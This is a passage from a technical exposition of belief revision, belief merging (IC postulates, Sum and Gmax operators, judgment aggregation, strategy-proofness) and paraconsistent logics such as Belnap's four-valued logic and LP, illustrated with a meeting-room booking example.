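The two methods are closely related, since a world of rank k behaves much like a world with probability ε^k, where ε is a tiny positive number. Ranks are easier to supply because they need only rough orders of magnitude, but they cannot represent the difference between a 60% and a 70% chance. A ranking agent also needs a strength for each message, whereas conditioning treats every message as certain. Jeffrey's rule generalizes conditioning by taking a new probability for s as its input, and Spohn's rule is its counterpart for ranks.

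Conditioning fails if the agent gave s a probability of zero, because the formula then divides by zero. An agent can avoid this at first by giving every possible statement a positive probability, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this does not help with repeated revision. Once the agent has conditioned on not-d, the probability of d is zero, so it cannot learn later that the door is unlocked. A ranking agent can still learn this, because every world keeps a finite rank.

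If an agent instead believes every statement whose probability exceeds some threshold, it can believe d and believe p without believing "d and p". With a threshold of 0.95, this happens when "d and p" has probability 0.94 and "d and not-p" and "p and not-d" have 0.02 each, because d and p then have probability 0.96 each. Hansson (2023) avoids this by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are smaller than every positive real number. The agent believes whatever has a probability of 1 or infinitesimally less, and changes its probabilities by Jeffrey's rule. If the messages are consistent, its beliefs then change exactly as AGM requires.

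The order of messages doesn't matter for conditioning, as long as their joint probability is positive. Learning s and then t gives the same result as learning "s and t" at once. Order can matter with Jeffrey's rule. If one input sets the probability of d to 0.2 and another sets it to 0.8, d ends up with the probability set by the later input.

With ranks, order does not matter if some world of rank 0 makes all the messages true. Each message then only adds its strength to the ranks of the worlds where it is false, and the sum is the same in any order. Once a message conflicts with the agent's beliefs, the agent also has to lower some s-world to rank 0, and the size of that drop depends on what it heard earlier. This dependence on order comes from the success postulate. An agent could give up success, add m to the ranks of the worlds where the message is false, and then subtract the same number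 from all ranks so that the lowest is 0. Order would then never matter, but a weak report would not always change the agent's mind. With the ranks above, a report of not-d with strength 1 would leave the agent believing d, though less firmly. The improvement operators that Konieczny and Pino Pérez proposed in 2008 also make a statement more plausible without always making the agent believe it.

Operators that use only an ordering often produce the same beliefs whichever of two messages arrives first. Lexicographic revision does so whenever the messages are consistent with each other. Restrained revision does so unless each message alone would make the agent reject the other, as in the opening example. Even when the beliefs are the same, the resulting orderings can differ, and a third message can then lead to different beliefs.

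### Which policies reach the truth

The postulates concern how an agent's beliefs fit together, but a coherent agent can still hold false beliefs forever. Learning theory instead studies whether a method eventually settles on the true answer as data come in. Kevin Kelly applied this test to iterated revision in a 1999 paper on reliability and "inductive amnesia".

The opening example shows how badly a policy can fail the test. Suppose the door is locked, the projector is broken, and the agent keeps receiving alternating true reports, first not-d and then not-p. The natural agent moves to 01, then to 10, and alternates between the two forever. At every step it accepts the new report and takes back the previous one, while the true world stays at the bottom of its ordering. A restrained agent does the same, so satisfying independence does not prevent this failure.

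A lexicographic agent reaches 00 after two reports and stays there, as does a Bayesian agent that gave 00 a positive probability. A ranking agent that starts with 00 at rank 5 and gives each report strength 1 takes four reports, because it needs repeated evidence before it stops believing the technician.

The methods also handle errors differently. If a false report of d arrives, the lexicographic agent believes it, but the next true report of not-d corrects the mistake. With single-statement reports like these, a lexicographic agent eventually reaches the truth as long as errors stop at some point and a true report about each basic statement arrives after the last error. For the Bayesian agent, a false report may have a probability of zero, which makes conditioning on it undefined. If the false report comes first, conditioning on it permanently rules out the true world. The usual remedy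 is to condition on the fact that someone reported d and to include a probability that the report is wrong.

If errors never stop, an agent that satisfies success, meaning it always accepts the latest report, cannot settle on the truth, because it believes each false report at least until the next correction. An agent that adds up the strengths of reports without always accepting the latest one can settle. Suppose every report has strength 1 and, for each basic statement, true reports outnumber false ones by an ever-growing margin. The rank of every false world then rises without limit relative to the true world's, so from some point on the agent believes the truth and no single error changes that. This fits the encyclopedia's observation that methods outside the AGM postulates have usually been prominent in learning theory.

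### Agents with beliefs about each other

Agents that work together also need to keep track of what the others believe. If the booking agent learns that the door is locked, it matters whether its colleague knows that the booking agent has learned this. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (Thielscher and Son, 2026) adapts the AGM, Darwiche–Pearl and independence postulates to this setting. It represents all the agents' beliefs in a single Kripke structure, a network of worlds in which each agent has its own arrows from a world to the worlds it considers possible there. Following the colleague's arrows and then the booking agent's shows what the colleague believes the booking agent believes.

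A message now has the form "agent a comes to believe s". Most of the postulates carry over if they compare only beliefs about the world, not beliefs about beliefs. Thielscher and Son add a second consistency postulate: if a learns something consistent, any other agent whose beliefs were consistent must still have consistent beliefs. Independence still implies DP4 but no longer implies DP3, because an operator might repair one agent's contradictory beliefs when a different agent learns something.

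They show that a multi-agent version of full-meet revision satisfies the AGM postulates, DP1, DP3 and DP4, but not DP2 or independence. Suppose the booking agent has no view about the door, hears that it is unlocked, and then hears that it is locked. The second message conflicts with the first, so the operator erases everyone's beliefs about the world, including the colleague's belief about when the meeting starts. If the second message had arrived alone, the colleague would have lost no beliefs.

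A more refined operator first checks whether s conflicts with agent a's beliefs. If there is no conflict, the agent rules out the worlds where s is false. If there is a conflict, the agent changes each world it considered possible so that s becomes true there. Other agents keep their beliefs about the world. This operator satisfies the AGM postulates, but it satisfies DP1 and DP2 only under restrictions.

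Thielscher and Son then simplify the operator by leaving out the check, so that a always changes each world separately. They state that the result satisfies every postulate, but as defined it seems to violate vacuity. In the earlier example of two lights that are both on or both off, an agent that sees a photograph of B's light on should conclude that A's is on too. The simplified operator in effect performs update instead of revision. It turns the world where both are off into one where only B's light is on, so the agent draws no conclusion about A's light.

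None of these postulates restricts what an agent believes about another agent's beliefs after a message. Two operators could satisfy all of them and still give different results for whether the colleague now thinks the booking agent knows about the locked door. Thielscher and Son leave postulates for such beliefs to future work.

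## Merging reports from several sources

Ana, Ben and Cara have each checked the meeting room, and the booking agent has no reason to trust one more than another. Ana reports 111, meaning the door is unlocked, the projector works and the room is usable. Ben reports 100, meaning the door is unlocked but the projector is broken and the room is unusable. Cara reports 010, meaning the door is locked, the projector works and the room is unusable. Revision needs one statement to take priority over the rest, and none of these reports does.

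An obvious method is to vote on each statement separately:

| | d | p | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cara | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

All three reports obey the rule that u holds exactly when d and p both hold. The majority's answers, 110, break it.

*An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) illustrates what legal scholars call the doctrinal paradox with three judges who must rule for the plaintiff exactly when there was a contract and the defendant breached it. One judge finds a contract but no breach. Another finds no contract, but thinks the defendant would have breached one. The third finds both. The plaintiff wins if the court votes separately on the contract and the breach and derives the verdict from the results, but loses if it votes directly on the verdict.

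The booking agent has the same two options, and both overrule a majority on at least one statement. Belief merging chooses among whole worlds instead of deciding each statement separately, so its result cannot break the rule.

### The postulates IC0 to IC8

A profile E is the collection of the sources' belief bases K₁, …, Kₙ. Each base must be consistent, and the same base may occur several times. An integrity constraint c is a statement that the result must satisfy whatever the sources say, such as the rule about the room. Write Δ(E, c) for the result of merging E under c, and E + F for the profile that joins the groups E and F. The sign ∧ means "and", and ≡ means "is equivalent to". Konieczny and Pino Pérez require the following of a merging operator:

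| Name | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| IC0 | Δ(E, c) implies c | The result satisfies the constraint |
| IC1 | If c is consistent, so is Δ(E, c) | The result is never contradictory if it can be avoided |
| IC2 | If K₁ ∧ … ∧ Kₙ ∧ c is consistent, Δ(E, c) is equivalent to it | If nothing conflicts, the agent accepts everything |
| IC3 | If E ≡ F and c ≡ c′, then Δ(E, c) ≡ Δ(F, c′) | Wording and the order of the sources make no difference |
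| IC4 | If K₁ and K₂ both imply c, Δ({K₁, K₂}, c) is consistent with K₁ exactly when it is consistent with K₂ | The result does not side with one of two sources |
| IC5 | Δ(E, c) ∧ Δ(F, c) implies Δ(E + F, c) | A world that both groups select stays selected when they join |
| IC6 | If Δ(E, c) ∧ Δ(F, c) is consistent, Δ(E + F, c) implies it | If the groups select some world in common, the joint group selects no others |
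| IC7 | Δ(E, c) ∧ t implies Δ(E, c ∧ t) | A selected world stays selected under a tighter constraint that still allows it |
| IC8 | If Δ(E, c) ∧ t is consistent, Δ(E, c ∧ t) implies Δ(E, c) | If any selected world survives the tighter constraint, no new world joins it |

Under IC2, merged reports can support conclusions that no single report supports. If Ben reports only that the door is unlocked and Cara only that the projector works, the agent concludes that the room is usable, which neither of them said or could have inferred alone.

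Two further postulates separate two styles of merging. The majority postulate requires that for some number n, Δ(E + nF, c) implies Δ(F, c), where nF is n copies of the group F. This means that if any group's view is repeated enough times, the merged result implies everything that follows from merging that group alone.

The arbitration postulate favors compromise instead. It applies to two sources and two constraints, neither of which implies the other:

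If Δ({K₁}, c) ≡ Δ({K₂}, c′), and Δ({K₁, K₂}, exactly one of c and c′) ≡ exactly one of c and c′, then Δ({K₁, K₂}, c or c′) ≡ Δ({K₁}, c).

Suppose, for example, that a world is just a pair of values for d and p, leaving usability aside, and that one source reports 11 and the other 00. The first source prefers 10 to 00 because 10 is closer to its report, and the second prefers 10 to 11 for the same reason. If the two sources together are indifferent between 11 and 00, the postulate requires them to choose 10 out of all three.

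### A ranking for each group

As with revision, an operator that satisfies the postulates amounts to a ranking of worlds. Each profile E now gets its own ranking, which allows ties, and the theorem that Konieczny and Pino Pérez report is that an operator satisfies IC0 to IC8 exactly when

worlds of Δ(E, c) = the worlds ranked highest for E among those where c is true

and the rankings meet these conditions:

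1. If some worlds fit every base in E, they share the top rank and all others come below them.
2. Equivalent profiles have the same ranking.
3. For two bases K₁ and K₂, every world of K₁ has some world of K₂ ranked at least as high for the pair.
4. If two groups each rank w at least as high as v, so does the joint group, and if one of them ranks w strictly higher, so does the joint group.

The third condition corresponds to IC4 and the fourth to IC5 and IC6. For a majority operator, the ranking must also follow any group that is repeated often enough. For an arbitration operator, the ranking must put w above both v and x whenever one source ranks w above v, the other ranks w above x, and the two sources together rank v and x equally.

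With a single source, merging is AGM revision. If k ∘ s is defined as Δ({k}, s), the new statement s is the constraint. IC0 then becomes R1, IC2 becomes R2, IC1 becomes R3, IC3 becomes R4, and IC7 and IC8 become R5 and R6. The other three postulates concern how sources relate to each other. The merged result must satisfy the constraint, just as the success postulate requires revised beliefs to include the new information, so an agent that merges still has to decide which statements to treat as constraints.

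Update also has a counterpart in merging, which Konieczny and Pino Pérez call confluence. In their example, Mary wants a small, cheap car that isn't German. Peter will accept either a small, expensive German car or a big, cheap non-German one. Most merging operators return a cheap non-German car, small or big, just as they would if Peter hadn't mentioned the German one. Confluence merges Mary's wish with each of Peter's options separately and keeps all the results, which is safer if he might still choose the German car.

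### Sum and Gmax

Distance-based merging builds the ranking from a measure of how far apart two worlds are. As in Dalal's operator, a world's distance from a base is its distance from the nearest world where the base is true. This gives every world a list of distances, one for each source, and there are two standard ways to compare the lists:

- **Sum** adds the distances, and the lowest total wins.
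- **Gmax** sorts each list from largest to smallest and compares the largest entries first, then the next largest, and so on. The list with the smaller entry at the first difference wins.

Whatever the distance, sum gives a majority operator and Gmax an arbitration operator. For the three reports about the room, with the rule as the constraint, Hamming distance gives:

| World | Ana (111) | Ben (100) | Cara (010) | Sum | Sorted |
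|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2, 2, 0 |
| 100 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2, 2, 0 |
| 010 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2, 2, 0 |
| 000 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3, 1, 1 |

Both methods leave 111, 100 and 010 tied and exclude 000. The agent therefore believes that at least one of the door and the projector is in order, but has no view on whether the room is usable. That seems right, since the colleagues are equally credible and no two agree. Without the constraint, 110 would win with a sum of 3. When there is no constraint and each source reports a single world, minimising the Hamming sum amounts to a majority vote on each statement.

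Sum and Gmax come apart in an example from Konieczny and Pino Pérez, who use the same operators for wishes as for beliefs. Four co-owners of an apartment building are deciding whether to build a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park. Building two or more raises the rent. Two owners want all three and don't care about the rent. A third wants nothing built and no increase. The fourth wants the tennis court and the car park without an increase, which the constraint makes impossible. These are the distances for four of the permitted outcomes:

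| Outcome | Owners 1 and 2 | Owner 3 | Owner 4 | Sum | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, higher rent | 0 each | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4, 1, 0, 0 |
| Court and car park, higher rent | 1 each | 3 | 1 | 6 | 3, 1, 1, 1 |
| Court or car park alone, same rent | 2 each | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2, 2, 1, 1 |
| Nothing, same rent | 3 each | 0 | 2 | 8 | 3, 3, 2, 0 |

The result with Sum is to build all three facilities, at a total distance of 5, although the third owner gets the opposite of what they asked for on every point. The result with Gmax is to build either the tennis court or the car park and leave the rent unchanged.

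No owner asked for a single facility, but it is a reasonable compromise. Compromise makes less sense for facts. If one colleague reports 11 and another 00, merging with Gmax gives the result that exactly one of the door and the projector is in order, which both colleagues deny. Konieczny and Pino Pérez give the example of several doctors who propose different treatments, where picking one treatment is better than blending them. The operator Gmin compares the smallest distances first, so it satisfies IC0 to IC8 and selects only worlds that at least one source allowed, if the constraint permits any. For the two colleagues' reports, it leaves 11 and 00 tied.

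### The link to judgment aggregation

Judgment aggregation studies how a group should answer a fixed list of connected yes-or-no questions, called the agenda. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule meets all of these conditions:

- It accepts any combination of complete and consistent individual answers.
- It always returns one complete and consistent set of group answers.
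- It treats all voters alike.
- It decides each question by the votes on that question alone, in the same way for every question.

The theorem does not apply to merging, because merging can return a tie and considers all the statements together. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2017), in *An Introduction to Belief Merging and its Links with Judgment Aggregation*, argue that the last condition was unreasonable in any case. In their example, six people vote on five statements and on a sixth, that the five are not all true. One of the five gets 4 votes to 2, the other four get 5 to 1, and the sixth is unanimous. These majorities are inconsistent, so the group has to reject a statement, and the natural choice is the one with only 4 votes. In another vote, each of the five gets 4 votes and the sixth gets only 2, so the majority view is consistent and the group should accept all five. The same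 4 to 2 vote should therefore lead to rejection in one case and acceptance in the other.

The two theories also start from different information, since a judgment rule uses only the answers to the agenda. Suppose two people believe "p or q" and a third believes "p or not-q". If all three are asked about p, none of them knows whether it is true. Merging combines their beliefs first, and the result implies p.

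The choice of questions can also distort the result. Suppose four colleagues each believe a different combination of door and projector states, and the agent asks about only three of the combinations. A majority rejects each of the three, so the agent concludes that the fourth is true, although three of the four colleagues reject it too. Merging with the Hamming sum leaves all four combinations tied. Everaere et al. show that the two approaches can be made to agree if the agenda contains a question about every possible world, but the number of worlds doubles with each additional basic statement.

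### Whether the fairness postulate is too strong

Konieczny, Lang and Marquis (2004) concede in *DA2 merging operators* that IC4 "may appear very strong in some cases". Suppose two identical sensors test the projector. Each misses a fault three times in ten but never reports a fault in a working projector. If one reports a fault and the other doesn't, the projector is certainly broken. IC4 forbids this conclusion because it agrees with one report and contradicts the other, even though a fault report from either sensor is stronger evidence than a report of no fault.

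A defender can say that the agent should have recorded each "no fault found" as no information, because one such reading is only weak evidence that the projector works. IC2 would then give the right answer for two readings. But ten such readings are strong evidence that the projector works, since the chance of missing a fault ten times in a row is about six in a million, and the agent would learn nothing from them.

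In *Belief Merging Operators as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis give another reason to treat IC4 as optional. They study operators that pick the worlds in which the reports would have been most probable. Such an operator satisfies IC0, IC1, IC7 and IC8 however the sources err, and IC5 and IC6 if the sources err independently. IC2 and IC4 don't follow from either assumption.

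IC4 covers only bases that imply the constraint, so it can also fail to protect a source that deserves it. Suppose Ana reports only that the door is unlocked and the projector works, not whether the room is usable. Her base is true in 111 and 110, and 110 breaks the rule, so IC4 doesn't cover it. Cara reports 010. The Hamming sums are 2 for 111, 1 for 010 and 3 for the other two permitted worlds, so the agent believes Cara. If Ana had added the obvious conclusion that the room is usable, 111 and 010 would have tied at 2.

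Schwind, Konieczny and Marquis, in *Belief base rationalization for propositional merging*, object to this use of worlds that violate the constraint, especially when the constraint is a physical law. They propose to "rationalize" each base with respect to the constraint during merging. In the room example, this would mean removing 110 from Ana's base before measuring any distances. Rationalizing the bases would be wrong for the co-owners, because the fourth owner wants two facilities at the old rent, and it matters how close each permitted outcome comes to that.

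### Sources of unequal reliability

If some sources are more reliable than others, the agent can multiply each source's distances by a weight. A small difference in weights can change the conclusion. If Ana has weight 1.01 and the other two have weight 1, then 111 scores 4 while 100 and 010 score 4.02, and the agent concludes that the room is usable. An agent that isn't sure of its weights to within 1% should probably keep the tie that equal weights produce.

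For a single yes-or-no question, the weights can come from the odds formula in Singh's memory system. A source with reliability r multiplies the odds by r/(1 − r), so its weight in a sum should be the logarithm of that factor. Five independent sources that are each right 60% of the time multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and six multiply them by about 11.4. A source that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds by 9, so it outweighs five of the 60% sources but not six.

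The weights have to mean the same thing for every source, which Konieczny and Pino Pérez call the commensurability assumption. This is plausible for identical sensors but much less so when each source rates its own confidence, because one person's "fairly sure" may be another's "certain". Some operators avoid the assumption, but they are far more cautious.

Weights also matter in repeated revision. Konieczny and Pino Pérez describe a proposal by Delgrande, Dubois and Lang in which a message overrides any number of contrary messages with smaller weights. Lexicographic revision, which ranks possible worlds by the latest message first, behaves as if each message had a greater weight than any earlier one. Delgrande, Dubois and Lang object that if the messages concern an unchanging world, arriving later is no reason for a message to be preferred. They argue that the agent should weight each message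 by its reliability and merge them all.

### A source that contradicts itself

If Ana reports both that the door is unlocked and that it is locked, no world fits her message, so there is no nearest world from which to measure a distance. Discarding the message could lose other useful information. Konieczny and colleagues introduced DA2 operators, which handle this by aggregating twice. They first combine the distances to the separate entries of each base, then combine the results across sources. The two steps may use different rules.

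Suppose Ana's entries are d, not-d and p, and Ben's only entry is not-d. With Hamming distance and sums in both rounds, the result is:

| World (d, p) | Ana: d | Ana: not-d | Ana: p | Ana's total | Ben: not-d | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Ana's two entries about the door cancel out, so the agent relies on Ben's report about the door. It still uses Ana's entry about the projector, and concludes that the door is locked and the projector works.

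The method's result depends on how a source divides its message into entries. If Ana mentions the projector twice in different words, both entries count. Konieczny and colleagues see some merit in this, because it gives more importance to what a source states explicitly than to what merely follows. This dependence also means IC3 can fail. An older approach pools the entries of all the sources and works with the pool's maximal consistent subsets. It also handles sources that contradict themselves, but it discards information about which source said what, and usually about how many sources said it.

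### Whether merging finds the truth

A summary that satisfies the postulates represents the reports fairly, but it can still be false. The best-known argument that groups find the truth is the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. If each member of a jury has the same chance, above one half, of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the members err independently, then the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows. If each member is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a jury of three and 95% of the time in a jury of fifteen.

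Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, in *The Epistemic View of Belief Merging*, extend the theorem to sources that may be unsure and therefore allow several worlds. Let h be the chance that a source's base includes the true world, and f the highest chance that it includes any particular false world. The theorem assumes that:

- h is greater than f
- every source has the same chance of including any given world
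- the sources are independent, meaning that once the true world is fixed, learning what one source reports tells you nothing more about what another will report

Under these assumptions, adding sources drives toward 1 the probability that more sources allow the true world than allow any false one. By the law of large numbers, the share of sources that allow the true world settles near h, and the share that allow any given false world settles at f or below. h and f can each be above or below one half. A source that allows every world has h = 1 but also f = 1, so it doesn't meet the assumptions.

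An operator that counts how many sources allow each world therefore finds the truth in the limit. This is distance-based merging with the drastic distance, which is 0 for identical worlds and 1 for different ones. Sum and Gmax agree under this distance, so the operator satisfies both the majority and arbitration postulates. Gmin also finds the truth with any distance.

Sum and Gmax with Hamming distance can fail to find the truth even when there are many independent sources. Suppose the door is locked and the projector is broken, so the truth is 00. Among the sources, 40% report 00, 30% report 10 and 30% report 11. The truth is the most common report, but 60% of the sources say that the door is unlocked, so the Hamming sum selects 10. Gmax also selects 10, because it is the only outcome that differs from every report by at most one digit.

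According to the paper on maximum likelihood, the Hamming sum is still the best estimator when a report becomes less likely with each basic statement it gets wrong, as with noisy sensors. Counting sources is best when each source has the same chance of misjudging any world, however close that world is to the truth. So the agent needs some idea of what kinds of errors its sources make before it chooses a distance.

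The number of sources needed depends mostly on the gap between h and f. *The Epistemic View of Belief Merging* ran simulations with seven basic statements, which give 128 possible worlds, and set h at 0.9. Identifying the true world more than 90% of the time took 40 sources when f was 0.6, 230 when f was 0.8 and 800 when f was 0.85. With ten basic statements (1,024 worlds), h at 0.7 and f at 0.4, fewer than 50 sources were enough.

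### Copied and correlated reports

The assumption most likely to fail is that the sources are independent. When fifteen independent sources are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 95% of the time. If four of the fifteen reports are copies of a fifth, the majority is right only 81% of the time. Deleting the four copies would leave eleven independent reports, whose majority is right 92% of the time, so counting the copies is worse than discarding them. If eight or more of the fifteen are copies of a single report, they form the majority and accuracy falls to 70%.

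Sources can also share an error without copying each other. Suppose they all consult the same online calendar, which is wrong one day in ten, and on those days they are all wrong. On other days they err independently, and each is right 70% of the time overall. No matter how many of them the agent asks, the majority can't be right more than 90% of the time. *The Epistemic View of Belief Merging* cites work showing that the jury theorem can hold without independence, but it clearly doesn't hold under this kind of dependence.

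Under the postulates, a copied report can change the result of merging. Suppose someone forwards Ben's message about the room, and the agent counts it as a fourth report. The first three reports left 111, 100 and 010 tied, and the forwarded message alone selects 100. By IC5 and IC6, merging all four must select only the world common to both results, which is 100. This holds for every operator that satisfies the postulates and produces the same tie from the first three reports. A rule that uses only the largest distance gives the same result with or without the copy, so it violates IC6.

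A profile records what the sources report but not where they got it, so a copy looks the same as an independent confirmation. The agent has to trace the reports to their origins and remove copies before merging them.

In an example from Konieczny and Pino Pérez, two candidate worlds each differ from each of four reports on exactly one statement. In the first world, all four sources are wrong about the same statement, while in the second, each is wrong about a different one. The Hamming distances are identical, so neither sum nor Gmax can distinguish the two worlds. But if the four sources might have relied on the same calendar, the first world is more plausible, because a single bad entry would explain all four errors. Conflict-based operators can make this distinction because they record which statements are in dispute instead of just counting them.

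### Sources that misreport

A source that cares about the result may do better by lying. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2007), in *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging*, call an operator strategy-proof if no source can ever gain from this, even when it knows all the other reports. They measure a source's satisfaction in three ways:

- **Weak:** the source is satisfied if the result is consistent with its real base.
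- **Strong:** the source is satisfied if the result implies its real base.
- **Gradual:** satisfaction is the share of the selected worlds that the source's real base allows.

In one example, three friends are planning a holiday. Three digits show whether it is long, whether they go to the seaside and whether they go to the mountains. Marie would accept 000, 001 or 111, Alain 001 or 110, and Pierre 000 or 110. The Hamming sum leaves 000, 001 and 110 tied at 1, so the friends might take a long seaside holiday, which Marie doesn't want. If she hides that she would accept 111, the closest option to 110 on her list becomes 000, which differs from it by two digits instead of one. The total for 110 then rises to 2, and only 000 and 001 remain.

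The main results show when an operator is safe from such lies:

| Operator | Weak and strong satisfaction | Gradual satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Drastic distance, any way of combining | Always | Always |
| Hamming sum | If the source's real base allows only one world, or there are two sources and no constraint | If the source's real base allows only one world |
| Hamming Gmax | Weak: no guarantee. Strong: if the real base allows only one world, there are two sources and there is no constraint | No guarantee |

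Ana, Ben and Cara each believe in a single world, so none of them can gain by lying under the Hamming sum. Gmax is more vulnerable because it favours compromises, and a source can shift the compromise by exaggerating. Suppose there are three unconnected statements, one source believes 001 and the other reports 111. If the first source is honest, Gmax selects 011 and 101, which are halfway between the two reports. If it claims 000 instead, Gmax selects every world except 000 and 111, so the selected worlds now include the source's real belief, 001.

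These guarantees depend on how one measures satisfaction. If the measure also counts how close the result comes to a source's view when it excludes that view, none of the operators in the table is strategy-proof, even with two sources whose beliefs each allow only one possible world. This resembles the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which rules out strategy-proof voting under a few reasonable conditions.

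Counting sources with the drastic distance satisfies IC0 to IC8, finds the truth in the limit and resists lies on all three measures, but it ignores near misses. If all three colleagues report 110, which breaks the rule, every permitted world differs from every report, so the agent believes only the rule. The Hamming sum would at least exclude 000.

Strategy-proofness also assumes that each source files one report. Someone who can send messages under several names can make a report prevail under any majority operator, without devising a clever lie, by repeating it enough times.

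## Reasoning and revising while contradictions remain

Revision and merging give the agent consistent beliefs whenever they can, but the agent may have to answer questions before it knows which report to give up. Suppose one colleague reports that the door is unlocked, another reports that it is locked, and the agent has tested the projector itself. Its base is {d, not-d, p}. The agent should be able to conclude p, but not x, the claim that the building has no roof. Classical logic also yields x, by explosion. To avoid this, the agent can apply classical logic only to consistent parts of the base or use a weaker logic on the whole base.

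### Maximal consistent subsets

A maximal consistent subset of a base is a consistent subset that becomes inconsistent if one adds any other entry from the base. The base {d, not-d, p} has two, {d, p} and {not-d, p}. In 1970 Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed drawing classical conclusions from such subsets instead of from the whole base. Both subsets imply p, but only the first implies d, only the second implies not-d, and neither implies x. An agent that accepts only what follows from every such subset therefore concludes p and nothing about the door.

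Rescher and Manor also considered accepting whatever follows from at least one subset. The agent then accepts d and also accepts not-d, though never "d and not-d", because no consistent subset implies that. Benferhat, Dubois and Prade (2013), in *Argumentative inference in uncertain and inconsistent knowledge bases*, find the first rule too cautious and the second too permissive. They propose accepting a conclusion if some consistent part of the base supports it and none supports its negation. The rules give different results for a base with these entries:

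- the door is unlocked
- the door is locked
- if the door is unlocked, Ana is in the room
- if the door is locked, Ben has the key

| The agent accepts what follows from | Conclusions |
|---|---|
| The entries that take part in no conflict | Ana is in the room or Ben has the key |
| Every maximal consistent subset | The same |
| At least one subset, if none implies the opposite | Ana is in the room; Ben has the key |
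| At least one subset | All of these, and also d and not-d |

Under the third rule, the agent believes that Ana is in the room and that Ben has the key, but not their conjunction, because one conclusion depends on d and the other on not-d. Benferhat and colleagues accept this, since one can have conflicting reasons for compatible conclusions. But three or more conclusions can be jointly inconsistent even when no two contradict each other, so Benferhat and colleagues want a program to present its argument with each answer.

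The first two rules differ when every entry takes part in a conflict, as in the original meeting-room base {d, p, rule, not-u}. The first rule then has no entries to use, but the second still yields "d or p", because each of the four maximal consistent subsets contains d or p.

Another rule considers only the consistent subsets with the most entries. Suppose the agent holds d and two separate pairs of entries, each of which implies not-d. To restore consistency, the agent can either remove d or keep it and remove one entry from each pair. Removing d leaves more entries, so the agent concludes not-d, that the door is locked. This is reasonable if the pairs come from independent sources, but the count also depends on how someone divided the information into entries.

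All these methods share that weakness to some degree. If one colleague reports "d and p" as a single entry and another reports not-d, the maximal consistent subsets are {d and p} and {not-d}. The second does not imply p, so a cautious agent loses its belief about the projector because of a dispute about the door.

### More than two truth values

The other approach changes what counts as a consequence. In 1977 Nuel Belnap described a computer that answers questions from a database whose sources may disagree, using a semantics that Michael Dunn had developed. As Antunes and Rodrigues (2024), in *On Universally Free First-Order Extensions of Belnap-Dunn's Four-Valued Logic*, explain, Belnap treated information for and against a statement as independent. If one source affirms a statement, another may still deny it, and if no source affirms it, it doesn't follow that anyone has denied it. This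 gives four values:

- T: the computer has only information that the statement is true
- F: it has only information that the statement is false
- B: it has both
- N: it has neither

Jakl (2025), in *Four imprints of Belnap's useful four-valued logic in computer science*, writes each value as a pair, with 1 or 0 for support and 1 or 0 for opposition. T is then (1, 0), F is (0, 1), B is (1, 1) and N is (0, 0). "Not" swaps the two numbers. "And" takes the smaller support and the larger opposition, while "or" takes the larger support and the smaller opposition. The resulting table is:

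| a | not-a | a and T | a and B | a and N | a and F | a or T | a or B | a or N | a or F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | F | T | B | N | F | T | T | T | T |
| B | B | B | B | F | F | T | B | T | B |
| N | N | N | F | N | F | T | T | N | N |
| F | T | F | F | F | F | T | B | N | F |

A statement is at least true if its value is T or B. A conclusion follows from some premises if it is at least true under every assignment of values that makes all the premises at least true.

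For {d, not-d, p}, the first two entries can both be at least true only if d has the value B. p follows because its value must be T or B, but x does not follow because its value can be F. Unlike the cautious agent with maximal consistent subsets, this agent accepts both d and not-d. It also keeps p if p is given only as part of "d and p", because an "and" statement is at least true only if both sides are.

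Graham Priest's LP, or Logic of Paradox, from 1979, drops the value N and keeps the rest:

| a | not-a | a and T | a and B | a and F | a or T | a or B | a or F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | F | T | B | F | T | T | T |
| B | B | B | B | F | T | B | B |
| F | T | F | F | F | T | B | F |

The calculation for {d, not-d, p} is the same in LP. A statement with the value B is called a glut. In LP, "x or not-x" is always at least true, whereas in the four-valued logic it has the value N when there is no information about x. Every law of classical logic holds in LP, but some classical inferences are invalid.

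### The loss of disjunctive syllogism

The main inference lost is disjunctive syllogism, which goes from "d or x" and not-d to x. If d is a glut and x is false, then "d or x" and not-d both have the value B, so the premises are at least true and the conclusion is not. The argument for explosion therefore fails at its last step, which uses this inference.

The loss also affects topics on which nobody disagrees. Suppose the agent knows that room 1 or room 2 is free and that room 1 is not. It can't conclude in LP that room 2 is free, because the premises don't exclude a glut about room 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that LP also loses modus ponens, which infers b from a and "if a then b", when "if a then b" means "not-a or b".

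In LP, the booking agent's original premises, d, p, the rule and not-u, don't imply u. They do imply that at least one of d, p and u is a glut, but not which. The agent avoids concluding that the building has no roof, but it learns very little about where the mistake is.

A different "if" restores modus ponens. It gives "if a then b" the value of b when a is at least true, and T otherwise. *On the strongest three-valued paraconsistent logic contained in classical logic* (2017) studies LP with this kind of implication added. If the agent writes its rule this way, d and p imply u. Given not-u as well, it concludes that u is a glut and no longer has to suspect the door or the projector. The choice of "if" therefore affects where the conflict appears. The new "if" doesn't restore disjunctive syllogism or the inference from "if a then b" and not-b to not-a.

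### Keeping classical inference where there is no glut

Most paraconsistent logicians reply that they never meant to give up classical reasoning about consistent topics. But the agent still needs a way to tell which topics are consistent.

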